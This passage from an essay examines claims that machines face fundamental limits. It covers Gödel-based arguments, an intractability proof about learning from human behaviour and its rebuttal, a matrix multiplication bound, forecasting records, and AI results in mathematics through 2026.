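Turing had already answered this "mathematical objection" in 1950. He accepted that every particular machine has such limits, but said that people had only asserted, without proof, that the human intellect has none. He thought that our feeling of superiority when we catch a machine in a wrong answer is genuine but not very important, since we often give wrong answers ourselves and have beaten only that one machine. Adding the Gödel statement G of a formal system F to F as an axiom produces another system that proves G at once, although the new system has a Gödel statement of its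 own.

It is therefore fair to accuse Lucas and Penrose of making an exception for human beings. Their argument depends on the premise that people are consistent and can know it, and they have not supported that premise. A critic can point this out without guessing at their motives.

Gödel himself concluded more cautiously in 1951 that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that no human could ever solve. He was inclined to believe the first, but he did not say that his theorem proved it.

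### How Lucas and Penrose defended the premise

Lucas answered the charge that people contradict themselves by noting that an inconsistent formal system can prove anything, including that 2 + 2 = 5, whereas people who notice a contradiction give up one of the beliefs that led to it. He therefore compared human inconsistency to an occasional malfunction rather than treating it as part of how the mind is meant to work.

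This is a reasonable description of people, but an engineer could build a machine that withdraws statements in the same way. Gödel's theorem would not apply directly to everything such a machine asserted, so the machine would be exempt from the argument, just as the mathematician is. Being ready to correct one's mistakes is also different from knowing that none are left.

Lucas also argued that an opponent who offers a machine as a model of the mind must vouch for its consistency, and that the mathematician can then rely on this assurance to conclude that G is true. But the machine could rely on the same assurance. The opponent can also decline to name a machine. Paul Benacerraf suggested in 1967 that a person might be a machine and be unable to discover which one.

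In 1994 Penrose offered a version in which the mathematician does not need a separate proof that F is consistent. The mathematician supposes that she is F and takes herself to know that her methods are sound, meaning that they prove only truths. It follows that F remains sound if one adds the statement "I am F". She can then see that the Gödel statement of this enlarged system is true, although the system cannot prove it. Penrose concluded that the mathematician is not F.

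The philosopher David Chalmers replied to Penrose in 1995 that the contradiction comes from the mathematician's confidence in her own soundness, whether or not she is a machine. Let S be the sentence "The mathematician will never prove S." By assumption, she knows that everything she proves is true. If she proved S, it would be true, and so she would never prove it. Therefore, she will never prove S. But that is S itself, so she has proved it. This reasoning doesn't assume that she is a machine, so nobody who can reason about their own proofs in this way, human or otherwise, can have the complete confidence in them that Penrose's argument requires.

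Even a successful version of the argument would limit only machines that a computer can simulate. Penrose inferred that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate, and he worked with Stuart Hameroff on a theory of what that process might be. If such a process exists, Gödel's theorem does not rule out building a device that uses it too.

### A theorem about learning from human behaviour

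Lucas argued that no machine could equal a human mathematician, even in principle. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept that a computer could in principle think as people do, but say they have proved that nobody can build such a system in practice by training it on human behaviour. They call the problem intractable, meaning that the work needed grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem of size *n* = 100, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10^30.

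They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, trying to solve this problem under very generous conditions. She can collect as many error-free examples as she likes of situations paired with human behaviour, and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her program must be no longer than some fixed length, and she knows that a suitable program exists. The program needs to do only slightly better than chance. If 1,000 responses are possible in a situation and people might give ten of them, a program that responded at random would be humanlike 1% of the time, and hers would have to be humanlike only slightly more often. She also doesn't need to produce such a program on every attempt.

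To show that this is still intractable, van Rooij and colleagues connect it with an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone has a source of data in which each item is labeled 0 or 1, and knows that either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, and nearly all experts believe there is no fast general method for solving NP-hard problems.

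Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method. One could run it on the data from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each item as a situation and its label as the behaviour, and test the resulting program on fresh data. If, after enough repetitions, the best program clearly beat a coin toss, a perfect program must exist; otherwise, none does. This would be a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, so if Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, Dr Ingenia has no fast method.

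Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any system built in the next few decades or so is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind and will be at best a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations. If an AI seems very humanlike, they say, its testers have not been critical enough.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traced the mistake to a change in what the letter *D* stands for. In the description of Dr Ingenia's task, *D* is the source of her examples, which is human behaviour. In the proof, *D* can be any source from which a computer could draw samples quickly. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn from *every* such source, but Dr Ingenia only needs one that can learn from human behaviour.

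Human behaviour has a great deal of structure. Human chess moves, for example, obey the rules of chess, and photographs of natural scenes have regular patterns. By contrast, the proof allows a source that produces its labels with a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the output. A person could study millions of such examples and be no better at predicting the next one. The theorem therefore applies to people too, yet children learn to behave like people, partly by watching them.

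Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing "human behaviour" throughout with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics would be unaffected, so the proof would then show that no computer can learn to classify those photographs, which computers were already doing in 2012. One could even use it to "prove" that no computer can learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

Perhaps somebody can repair the proof, but they would need a mathematical description of human behaviour precise enough to show that this behaviour is hard to learn from. They would also have to account for real learning methods favouring some patterns over others, which is how these methods get round the no free lunch theorems. Another approach would be to find some part of human behaviour that nobody could learn to predict. Contrived examples are easy to find. No one could predict what a person will write when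 encoding a message with a secret random key, but that has little to do with whether AI can think. Guerzhoy says he has not proved that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved human-level AI to be inevitable.

Accusing these cognitive scientists of anthropocentrism would not have helped anyone find this mistake. A critic might have suspected them of wanting human minds to be special, but their proof is weak because nothing in it is specifically about humans. Guerzhoy only had to read the definitions and notice that one had changed.

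A repaired theorem would also be about how closely a system resembles people, which is different from how capable it is. The best chess programs win with moves that no person would choose. A system that failed Dr Ingenia's test in every situation could still be a superintelligence.

### The exact cost of multiplying matrices

Matrix multiplication has a limit that does hold for everyone. A matrix is a grid of numbers. In the textbook method for multiplying two *n* by *n* matrices, each of the *n*² entries in the answer is a sum of *n* products, so the method takes *n*³ multiplications, or eight for two-by-two matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven.

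Strassen's saving grows with size, because one can cut a large matrix into four blocks and treat the blocks like numbers. Each doubling of *n* then multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, so the work grows as roughly *n*^2.81. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, notes that using the trick twice reduces the multiplications needed for two four-by-four matrices from 64 to 49, and that in 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to do it with 48.

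Over the following decades, mathematicians lowered the exponent to about 2.37. It can't go below 2, since writing down the answer takes *n*² steps. According to IFLScience, most experts thought it would end up at 2. They had no proof, and Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) attributed opinions on the matter to "a sense of how the world should be."

The experts were wrong. In October 2026 an OpenAI model found methods with exponents as close as one likes to 9/4, or 2.25, and in November it proved that no method can have a lower exponent. Doubling the size of the matrices therefore multiplies the work by about 4.76, compared with 8 for the textbook method and 4 if they had been right. For matrices with *n* rows and columns, OpenAI's paper also gives a minimum number of multiplications and divisions, which is half of *n*^2.25, rounded up. This minimum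 is 500 million when *n* is 10,000, however many additions one does.

To prove the lower bound, the model used a different problem, checking a list for repeated entries. A network of simple components can do this by sorting the list, which brings equal entries together, and then comparing neighbours. As Kasanmascheff describes the argument, an exponent below 9/4 would allow many such networks, each with its own list, to be compressed into one smaller network. Repeating the compression would eventually give a network too small to do the job, according to another result in the same paper. So no method with an exponent below 9/4 exists.

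Van Rooij and colleagues had also reasoned by showing that a fast solution to one problem would give an impossibly fast solution to another. But the OpenAI proof is about the same task as its conclusion, and a computer has checked the exponent in the proof language Lean. The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun had announced in September that the exponent was 2, so his construction must contain a mistake.

Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams came across the result about lists while reading the paper. It shows that the number of logic gates needed to check a list for repeats must grow faster than the length of the list. The result is important in its own right because researchers had been looking for one of this kind about general circuits since the early 1970s. OpenAI had not mentioned this one in its announcement.

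The limit of 9/4 applies to every method that uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division and gives the exact answer for any entries, whether a person or a data centre does the arithmetic. It also applies to the model that discovered it. Intuition had been of little use on this problem and had made people too optimistic about what was possible.

The limit will probably make little difference to AI, even though modern AI systems spend much of their time multiplying matrices. NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* points out that the result will not make chatbots any faster. It won't slow them down either. The limit describes how the work grows as matrices become very large, but running time on real computers also depends on the hardware. Developers can also buy more chips, accept approximate answers, or use matrices that are mostly zeros,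 none of which the theorem covers.

### Hard cases and ordinary ones

Computer scientists usually classify a problem by its hardest cases, which someone with a practical task may never meet. Suppose a host has to draw up a guest list that follows rules such as "invite Ann or Bob" and "don't invite both Bob and Carol". With 50 possible guests there are 2^50 lists, or more than a thousand trillion. If each rule mentions only two people, a computer can quickly find a list that satisfies all the rules, or show that there is none. If each rule mentions three people, the problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that is fast in every case.

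This is a version of the satisfiability problem (SAT), which Guerzhoy uses to explain what is wrong with the theorem about Dr Ingenia. Although SAT is hard in general, a particular set of rules may be easy, for example if each rule has two people in it. In an interview that Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare* reproduces, Williams says that SAT is "solved all the time in practice" and that engineers rely on it to check designs, although every attempt to find a much faster method for the worst cases had failed.

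The same is true of other NP-hard problems. Finding the shortest route through a set of points is one of them, yet in 2006 mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no other was shorter. The number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits.

Many claims about hard problems also depend on unproved assumptions. One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which dates from the 1990s. It implies that for rules with three people each, the worst-case time must grow exponentially with the number of guests. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that hundreds of papers had relied on it. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved it false. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* quotes the company as saying that this "re-opens questions" about how quickly computers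 could do such tasks.

The disproof undercut the limits that those papers derived from the hypothesis, but it didn't show that any of the limits was false, since some may follow from a weaker assumption. It also leaves open whether SAT has a fast method for every case, because the time needed could grow more slowly than exponentially but still faster than any fixed power of *n*. The theorem about Dr Ingenia depends only on the weaker assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast general method, which nobody has refuted.

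Someone who cites a theorem about worst cases as a limit on AI should therefore show that the hard cases occur among the tasks people want done. For a few tasks, every case is hard. Suppose a spy encodes a six-letter message with a secret random key that is as long as the message, and uses the key only once. For every six-letter word there is a key that would have produced the same code, and all keys are equally likely. A superintelligence that had only the code could do no better than anyone else at telling whether it meant "attack" or "defend".

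## How past claims about machine limits have fared

Past claims about what machines will never do have a mixed record. Most claims about AI's limits come without a mathematical proof, and the usual reply to these is that people have made such claims before and been wrong, which makes the record sound more one-sided than it is. If people do regularly underrate machines, a new claim of this kind deserves some suspicion before anyone has examined it.

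### Flying machines, moon rockets and the chemistry of stars

The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke collected mistakes of this sort in two chapters of *Profiles of the Future* (1962), both called "Hazards of Prophecy". The first, reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017), describes the "failure of nerve", in which a person has all the relevant facts but can't accept what they imply. Clarke's most famous example is the American astronomer Simon Newcomb. At about the time the Wright brothers were mounting an engine on wings, Newcomb wrote that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could carry a person a long distance through the air. He considered this as fully demonstrated as any physical fact could be. After the Wrights flew, he conceded that flying machines might just be possible, but not with a passenger as well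 as a pilot.

Clarke thought Newcomb's mistake was to write about aerodynamics without understanding it. He did not accuse Newcomb of lacking imagination, because Newcomb had allowed that a wholly new discovery, such as a way to neutralise gravity, might make flight practical.

The second kind of mistake is the "failure of imagination", in which a person reasons correctly from the known facts but doesn't admit that a vital fact may still be undiscovered. Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017) reprints this chapter too, with its example of the philosopher Auguste Comte. In 1835 Comte wrote that people could work out the distances and motions of the heavenly bodies but could never know anything of their chemistry. He took the absence of any known method as proof that nobody would ever find one. Scientists later developed the spectroscope, which identifies chemical elements from the light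 they give off.

Some of the pessimists Clarke described had done calculations. In 1926 a Professor Bickerton worked out that a gram of matter needs 15,180 calories to escape the Earth's gravity, while a gram of nitroglycerine yields fewer than 1,500. The explosive could not lift itself into space, so he declared the idea of shooting at the moon basically impossible. But the fuel can burn close to the ground and give its energy to a much smaller payload. In 1941 the astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that a rocket would need a take-off weight of a million tons for every pound it carried to the moon and back. Clarke put the true figure at about one ton per pound. He found nothing wrong with Campbell's mathematics, but Campbell had assumed a very wasteful path and such slow acceleration that the rocket would burn most of its fuel working against gravity.

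These men's mistakes show that experts can be much too sure that something is impossible. But anthropocentrism can't explain the mistakes, because none of the men used human minds as a standard, and it may not be the main explanation when experts are wrong about AI either.

Clarke also chose examples that had failed, and many other claims of impossibility have held. In 1775 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would stop examining perpetual motion machines and attempts to square the circle, trisect the angle or double the cube. Nobody has built a perpetual motion machine since, and in the nineteenth century mathematicians proved that the three constructions are impossible with ruler and compass. The law of conservation of energy also dates from the nineteenth century, so the academicians were relying partly on their long experience of failed attempts. Turing thought this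 kind of induction had misled people about computers.

### What forecasters expected in 2022

A list of striking mistakes can't show how often people make them. A forecasting tournament is better evidence, because the participants write down their probabilities before anyone knows the outcome. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

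| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by a wide margin. If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied about a 3 in 100,000 chance that all four would happen. But they were not independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models caused all of them. Anyone who failed to foresee that improvement was bound to do poorly on every question, so the four results in the table are closer to a single large surprise than to four separate ones.

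The participants overestimated progress in two other technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Participants also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as the machines did. These errors make it harder to explain the AI results as ordinary caution, but they are also consistent with people being bad at predicting how fast any technology will move.

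The tournament tested beliefs about how soon AI would do something, whereas a claim about limits concerns whether AI can do it at all. Someone who gave a 2.3% chance of an olympiad gold by the summer of 2025 may have been certain of one by 2040. *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (Karnofsky, 2025) describes people who made stronger claims. The researchers who introduced MATH predicted that the existing approach to AI would not reach human level on it without new breakthroughs, but scores rose sharply after only minor adjustments. A technology entrepreneur offered $10,000 to anyone who could get a general-purpose language model to do a task he had designed to test long-term reasoning, and had to pay two days later. An economics professor bet in early 2023 that no AI would reliably get an A on his exam before 2029, and conceded within three months.

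### The belief that AI could not do original mathematics

Original mathematics was a much more plausible limit. Mathematicians were shocked when AI models solved five of the six olympiad problems in July 2025, but this did not settle whether the models could do research. As Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) explains, olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers, and some mathematicians had dismissed the models as too error-prone to be useful on open questions.

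Howlett's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the best model could answer six or seven out of ten research-level questions in a test called First Proof. In September OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. They proved in 88 hours that the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, an academic collaborating with someone at Anthropic said that OpenAI's model might have used his unpublished results. OpenAI denies this. If he is right, the proof is weaker evidence that AI can be original, but the case for AI originality no longer depends on this one result.

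On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. In one of them its model proved a large part of the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the zeros that matter of the zeta function have a real part of 1/2. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Earlier proofs had excluded zeros only from a thin, narrowing sliver. On 20 November Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the whole hypothesis, written in 17 million lines of the proof language Lean. Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*, quotes the organisations that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics as having "full confidence" in the proof.

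Claude has since proved Valiant's 1979 conjecture, which says roughly that some quantities are easy to define but take an unmanageable number of additions and multiplications to calculate. Nakanune.ru's *ИИ решил еще две важные математические задачи* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, with very little human help, proved the three-dimensional case of a conjecture that Hugo Hadwiger published in 1957. This case says that any solid without dents or holes can be covered by at most eight smaller copies of itself. A cube needs all eight, because no smaller copy can contain two of the cube's corners.

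*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, during the wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results, compared with about a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 problems, which is also about a fifth. The two counts overlap, so they are not independent, but neither supports the objection that AI is only good at counterexamples. A sceptic could have raised this objection because a single number can disprove a statement about all whole numbers, and a tireless searcher might find that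 number without much insight.

These results rebut the belief that AI cannot do original mathematics, so it no longer matters whether the people who held it were generalising from human mathematicians.

Many mathematicians had not held this view. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* recalls that in 2000 Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, predicted that computers would completely transform pure mathematics research within a century. Before the results of 2026, Terence Tao, also a Fields medallist, told Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that within a few years AI would probably be solving conjectures by the thousand. Tim Santens did write, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), that he had considered the October result on the zeta function "complete science fiction", but he would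 presumably have been nearly as amazed if a person had proved it, so his surprise was partly about the mathematics.

Some critics now place the limit elsewhere. The Russian academician Alexei Khokhlov says that AI solves problems people have set, and that nobody yet knows whether it can formulate its own. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу* lends this some recent support by crediting outside researchers with spotting the importance of the result about lists in OpenAI's matrix multiplication paper. But Khokhlov says "not yet", so it would be unfair to treat his claim about present systems as a claim about all future ones.

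In The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł objects that mathematics aims to learn why something is true and that the Riemann proof "doesn't answer it at all." The complaint is fair for this proof, whose author called his attempt at a readable version a travesty, but it would be a poor basis for claiming a general limit on AI. Claude wrote a persuasive 70-page article for Valiant's conjecture, and the computer scientist Amnon Shashua said in Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* that its choice of tools would never have occurred to a human mathematician.

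### Machines that were supposed to arrive sooner

People have also overrated machines. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction came true in 1997, 29 years late. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in 1985 they could not reliably recognise a face.

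Karnofsky quotes Steven Pinker's 1994 explanation that in AI "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard." Four-year-olds recognise faces and pick up pencils without effort, while chess and algebra take people years to learn. To someone who ranks tasks by how hard people find them, a program that plays chess or proves theorems seems to have done the difficult part already, and the rest should follow quickly. Simon may have had other reasons for his optimism, but anyone who reasoned this way overrated machines by taking the human mind as the standard, so anthropocentrism doesn't always lead to pessimism about AI.

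In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "just completely obvious" that AI would overtake them. He has since withdrawn the prediction. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) reports that since 2016 the Mayo Clinic in the United States has adopted more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and increased its number of radiologists by 55%.

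The number of radiologists is evidence about Hinton's advice to medical schools, but not good evidence about how well AI can read scans. A hospital that reads scans faster may order more of them, and radiologists also talk to surgeons and carry out procedures. A high AI score on a set of scans would therefore not have shown that Hinton's advice was right. Nor can someone who said in 2016 that AI would never read scans as well as a doctor cite the number of radiologists at the Mayo Clinic as proof.

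### What people would like to be true

Clarke noticed that experts often said "it couldn't be done" with unnecessary vehemence, and he did not know whether anyone had studied why. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin have studied this question for AI. In experiments published in 2023, they found that people who had read about advances in AI rated distinctively human traits as more essential to being human. This fits Turing's suspicion that people want something to remain unique to humans.

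Reading about AI may change people's views of what matters most to being human, but this is only indirect evidence of bias about machines. A woman who reads that computers write good essays, and decides that friendship matters more to being human than essays do, has changed her mind about people. She has made no prediction about computers, and her new view may be wiser than her old one. The charge of anthropocentrism would apply only if she then concluded, for no other reason, that a computer could never be a friend. Psychologists could test whether people do this by asking two groups for forecasts about AI with deadlines, one that had just read about AI and one that had read about something else, and later checking which group was more accurate.

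There is also anecdotal evidence of wishful thinking. Singal recounts how a graduate student's claim to have found a fatal flaw in the Riemann proof delighted people who believe AI's progress is mostly hype. But anyone can be prone to wishful thinking. AI companies have shares to sell, and a researcher who has spent a career on a technology has reasons to hope it has no limits.

### Why "never" claims always seem to lose

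Suppose that in 1970 a hundred people each named something that no machine would ever do, that half of them were right, and that machines have since done forty of the hundred things. A historian who looks for settled cases will find forty wrong claims and no correct ones, because one event can refute a claim that something will never happen, but no amount of time can prove it. The other sixty claims, of which fifty are right and ten are wrong, remain unsettled and get little attention.

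The opposite happens with optimists who give no date. "Machines will one day do this" can be proved right but never wrong, so a list of settled cases would make these optimists look infallible. Simon's forecast is famous as a mistake partly because he gave a deadline.

Tests of AI have a related problem. Karnofsky points out that researchers tend to design benchmarks that are neither too easy nor too hard for existing systems, since a test on which every system scores zero produces no interesting results. AI will naturally overtake many tests chosen this way. A long series of beaten benchmarks is therefore good evidence of how fast AI is improving, but weaker evidence of what it still cannot do. The ARC-AGI-3 games illustrate both points, since leading models went from under 1% to nearly full marks on them within 2026.

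Counts of AI's successes need the same care. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems to get its 372 solutions, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that the company has not released data on which ones the model failed to solve. Left to Solve, a website where volunteers lend their AI agents to mathematics, reported 2,616 solved problems within days of opening. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* explains that many of these were minor questions about number sequences, and that agents sometimes proved a mistranslated statement. A list of problems drawn up without regard to what AI could solve is a better starting point. The AI evaluator METR's *Q* (2026) uses old lists of open problems for this reason, though it calls the measure crude. First Proof had only ten questions,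 but everyone could see how many the model missed.

### When the new claim has an argument

Suppose someone surveyed past claims about machine limits, including those that still stand, and concluded that 80% of such claims are false. A new claim with nothing to support it would then have a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4.

Now suppose that the claim comes with an argument. What matters is how much more often people produce an argument this convincing for a real limit than for an imaginary one. If they do so ten times as often, the odds rise tenfold, from 1 to 4 to 10 to 4, and the claim has a 71% chance of being true. The same calculation for other cases gives:

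| Share of past claims that were false | No argument | Argument 10 times likelier if the limit is real | Argument 100 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 80% | 20% | 71% | 96% |
| 95% | 5% | 34% | 84% |

The poor record of past claims about machine limits is a strong reason to doubt a new claim made without an argument, but only a weak reason to doubt one with a strong argument. It is no reason to doubt a valid proof from true premises, such as the proof of how many operations it takes to multiply matrices.

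But arguments are easy to overrate. Newcomb believed he had proved his claim, and Campbell had several pages of correct mathematics. Those pages deserved little weight on their own, because the mathematics could be correct even if Campbell had chosen the wrong path for his rocket. But a reader in 1941 who looked up what Robert Goddard had already published about rockets could have found the false assumptions, and would then have had no need to ask how often astronomers are wrong. The record of past claims is most useful to people who cannot check the premises themselves.

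Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* makes a new limit claim. It concedes mathematics to AI but calls physics "AI-proof" at some level, because experiments have to decide between theories that all work on paper. The failure of the old belief about mathematics does little to weaken this argument, since mathematicians rarely need experiments. But like Kelly's point about waiting for experiments, the argument applies to human physicists too, so it doesn't show that people will stay ahead of AI. The article also mentions that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity. No human physicist has produced one either, and a single failed attempt by a current model is the kind of evidence that has gone out of date fastest.

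## How to tell a principled limit from a failure of imagination

Anyone who can check an argument should do so before asking how often similar claims have failed. The disputes since 1950 show what to look for:

| Limit claimed | Ground given | Was the charge of anthropocentrism fair? | What decided the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine will ever do X (Turing's objectors) | It seemed obvious, or no existing machine did it | Yes, where the ground was obviousness | Later machines did many of the things named |
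| Language models lack general intelligence (critics of Chen and colleagues) | No body, no goals of their own, unhumanlike mistakes | Partly, against the demand for a body | Still open, and much depends on the definition |
| Nothing can be "far smarter than a human" (Pinker, Kelly) | Intelligence is not a single quantity | No | A machine can be far ahead on every task on a list |
| No mind is general (LeCun) | The no free lunch theorem | No, and LeCun was the one who made it | The theorem averages over problems that are mostly noise |
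| A model that fails a test lacks the ability | The low score | Yes, where nobody had looked for auxiliary factors | Changing one factor and testing again |
| The best people are near the ceiling in persuasion and forecasting (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Irreducible error | Partly, since nobody had measured the ceiling | Experiments, for persuasion by text; forecasting is still open |
| No machine can equal a human mathematician (Lucas, Penrose) | Gödel's theorem | Yes, because they exempted people without showing why | Putnam found the unsupported premise |
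| Nobody can build a humanlike mind by training on behaviour (van Rooij and colleagues) | A proof of intractability | No | Guerzhoy found a definition that had changed |
| No exact method of multiplying matrices has an exponent below 9/4 | A proof | No | A computer checked the exponent |
| AI cannot do original mathematics | Models made too many errors | It no longer matters | AI did original mathematics |

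The charge of anthropocentrism did not settle any of these disputes. Even where it was fair, somebody still had to build a better machine, run an experiment or find a bad premise.

### Being unable to imagine something

Descartes wrote in 1637 that people might build a machine that spoke, and even one that cried out when somebody touched it in a certain place. But he was sure it could never choose its words to answer whatever anyone said to it, as even the most stupid person can. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence* (1988), suggests that the clockwork automata of the day had influenced this view. Descartes could see that ten thousand tiny gears would not be enough. He would have had no way to take seriously the idea of a million gears spinning millions of times a second, even though he would have found no contradiction in it.

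Dennett wanted to know how to distinguish genuine proofs of impossibility from "mere failures of imagination". He says that philosophers usually respond with more argument, and AI researchers with "Build it and see." In 1991 he described a common fault among philosophers as mistaking a failure of imagination for an insight into necessity. (Clarke used "failure of imagination" more narrowly, for people who forget that a vital fact may still be undiscovered.)

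Trying to build the machine sometimes proves the sceptic right. Hilary Putnam, who had found the flaw in Lucas's argument, doubted that researchers could ever program a computer with everything a sophisticated person knows, and expected the result to be dreadfully unimaginative if they did. Dennett pointed out that Douglas Lenat was already attempting almost exactly this with CYC, which was supposed to contain millions of facts, for example that people generally prefer not to have their feet cut off. Lenat's team worked on it for decades, and it never became generally intelligent. Dennett himself expected most scepticism about particular AI projects to turn out to be justified.

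Trying to build a machine is not always a good way to test a claimed limit on AI. One failed machine doesn't rule out a better design, and people who fear superintelligence want to know whether it is possible before somebody builds one. They have to rely partly on arguments and thought experiments.

A thought experiment can mislead people by making them picture the wrong thing. John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following rules. The man understands none of it, so Searle concluded that following rules isn't enough for a computer to understand either. Dennett (1993), in *Living on the Edge*, repeats his reply that a program able to hold such a conversation would have to perform billions of steps. Some readers have no idea whether a system that complicated would understand, and Dennett thinks this is enough to show that the thought experiment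 depends on their imagining something much too simple. He does not claim to have proved that computers understand.

Stephen Yablo, in *Is Conceivability a Guide to Possibility?* (1993), distinguishes two things people may mean when they say they can't conceive of something. They may mean that every situation they can imagine rules it out, as with a married bachelor, because any man they imagine as married is not a bachelor. Or they may mean only that they have failed to imagine a situation in which it clearly happens.

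Yablo uses Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as an example of a question that imagination leaves open. Imagining that a computer prints out a huge number and mathematicians hail it as a counterexample doesn't make it seem possible that the conjecture is false, because they might be wrong about the number. Nor does anything else one can imagine make it seem impossible that the conjecture is false.

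Most people who can't imagine a machine writing a great novel have tried to picture how a machine would do it and failed, without finding a contradiction in the idea. Their failure is very little evidence that no machine could write one.

### Being able to imagine it

Believers in superintelligence can also rely too much on imagination. Someone might imagine a scientist at a Nobel ceremony who thanks the people who supported her long search for transparent iron, then holds up something that looks like glass. In a passage quoted in *Moderate Modal Skepticism* (Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri), the philosopher Peter van Inwagen says that this person has not imagined a world with transparent iron. That would require imagining the metal's structure in about as much detail as a physicist needs to explain superconductivity. According to *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021), the scene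 would fit equally well with a practical joke or a fraud.

Most people asked to imagine a superintelligence that cures ageing in a week will picture the announcement, which would look the same if the cure didn't work. For the picture to be evidence that such a cure is possible, they would have to fill in what goes wrong in ageing cells, what the treatment does about it, and how anybody could tell within a week that it had worked.

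Van Inwagen thinks we can know about possibilities close to everyday life, such as that a table could have stood two feet to the left, but he distrusts judgements about remote ones. People once judged the distance of the stars by eye as confidently as that of nearby objects, and he thinks philosophers make a similar mistake when they trust their sense of what is possible far from ordinary experience. He has the same doubts about judgements of what is *necessary*, so "no machine could ever do that" deserves no more trust than "a superintelligence could do anything".

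The lack of a proof that something is impossible also doesn't show that it is possible. Van Inwagen imagines a map that marks some, but not necessarily all, of the uninhabitable islands. A settler would be foolish to choose an island just because it had no mark. Similarly, Pinker named no law of nature that a superintelligence would break, but this doesn't show that anyone could build one.

Van Inwagen accepts inferences from what exists to what is possible. Aaronson's argument about a sped-up Einstein is stronger than the story about ageing because it starts with a real person. The thousandfold speed-up still needs its own argument, and Aaronson's is that thinking may be a form of computation.

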